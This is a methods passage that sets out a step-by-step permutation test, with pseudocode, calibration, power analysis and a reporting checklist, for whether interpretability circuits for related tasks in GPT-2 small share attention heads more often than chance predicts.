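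This procedure combines the methods described so far with a correction for testing several families of circuits at once, and no published study appears to have followed it in full. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Suppose a researcher has circuits for 12 tasks, in three families of four: copying text, comparing numbers and matching verbs to subjects.

1. **State the claim.** Circuits in the same family share more heads than their sizes, their layers and the general popularity of each head predict. For each family, the statistic is the average number of heads shared by two of its circuits, minus the average number shared by one of its circuits and one from another family.
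2. **Choose what to randomise.** Randomise the membership matrix, because the claim is about which heads the circuits contain. A claim about performance would require random circuits and new model runs.
3. **Define the blocks.** Each layer is a block, and heads may replace only heads in the same layer. Leave out the MLP blocks, which a within-layer shuffle can't move.
4. **Choose the constraints.** Fix the number of heads each circuit has in each layer, and the number of circuits that use each head.
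5. **Draw.** Use curveball trades within layers and Besag and Clifford's hub. Each draw takes a fraction of a second and no model runs, so 9,999 draws are affordable.
6. **Rerun discovery where needed.** These shuffles don't change the prompts, so the draws don't require new searches. This holds only if the researcher chose the families and the cut-off for including a head without looking at the overlap being tested. One way is to set the cut-off on separate prompts.
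7. **Correct for three families.** With three tests at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false positive can be as high as 15 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, compare each family's standardised statistic with the largest of the three in every draw (a maximum-statistic correction).
8. **Calibrate.** Split the prompts of a single task into 12 random sets, run the search on each, and assign the circuits to three arbitrary families. Repeat this 200 times with 199 draws each. A correct 5 percent test should find a significant family in about 2 to 8 percent of runs. Circuits from one task may be unusually alike, so repeat the check with unrelated tasks in arbitrary families.
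9. **Measure power.** Take a random matrix from step 5 and give the four circuits in one family $k$ heads in common, each replacing another head in the same layer. Find the $k$ that the test detects half of the time.

Step 8 could fail if, for example, the search switches between two alternative sets of heads. Circuits would then form clusters for reasons unrelated to their families, and the shuffles would break up those clusters. The researcher could instead shuffle the family labels across whole circuits. There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 circuits into three groups of four, which is enough for a small p-value. However, this test requires the circuits to be exchangeable.

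In pseudocode, steps 5 and 7 look like this:

```
input: matrix B (12 circuits x 144 heads), family labels,
       layer of each head, trades per walk L, draws M = 9999

walk(B):
    repeat L times:
        pick one layer and two circuits at random
        pool the heads in that layer that only one of them contains
        deal the pool back at random, keeping both circuits' sizes
        (count the trade even if nothing changed)
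    return B

statistics(B):
    for each family f:
        T[f] = mean overlap of pairs within f
               - mean overlap of pairs between f and other families
    return T

T[0] = statistics(B)
hub  = walk(B)
for m = 1 to M:
    D = walk(hub)
    stop with an error if any fixed total in D differs from B
    T[m] = statistics(D)

stop if any family's statistic never varies
Z = T, standardised for each family over cases 0 to M
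for m = 1 to M:
    top[m] = largest Z[m][f] over the three families
for each family f:
    p[f] = (1 + number of m with top[m] >= Z[0][f]) / (1 + M)
```

The researcher should choose $L$ in a trial run that doesn't use the family labels, for instance by increasing $L$ until further increases no longer make the matrices less like the original.

Settling the plan before the main run also helps. Mahale published a time-stamped plan and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. A log recorded every later change and whether Mahale had already seen the result it affected.

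A report of the test should include:

- the claim, the null hypothesis, and any changes to the plan
- what every draw preserves, and how the observed case compares with the draws on other properties
- the number of draws, the number of distinct ones, and the smallest possible p-value
- the observed statistic in its original units, with the mean, spread and range of the null ensemble
- how many circuits, families and settings the researcher tried, and the correction used
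- the false-positive rate in calibration, with the number of runs, and the smallest effect the test detects half of the time
- the membership matrix, code and random seeds
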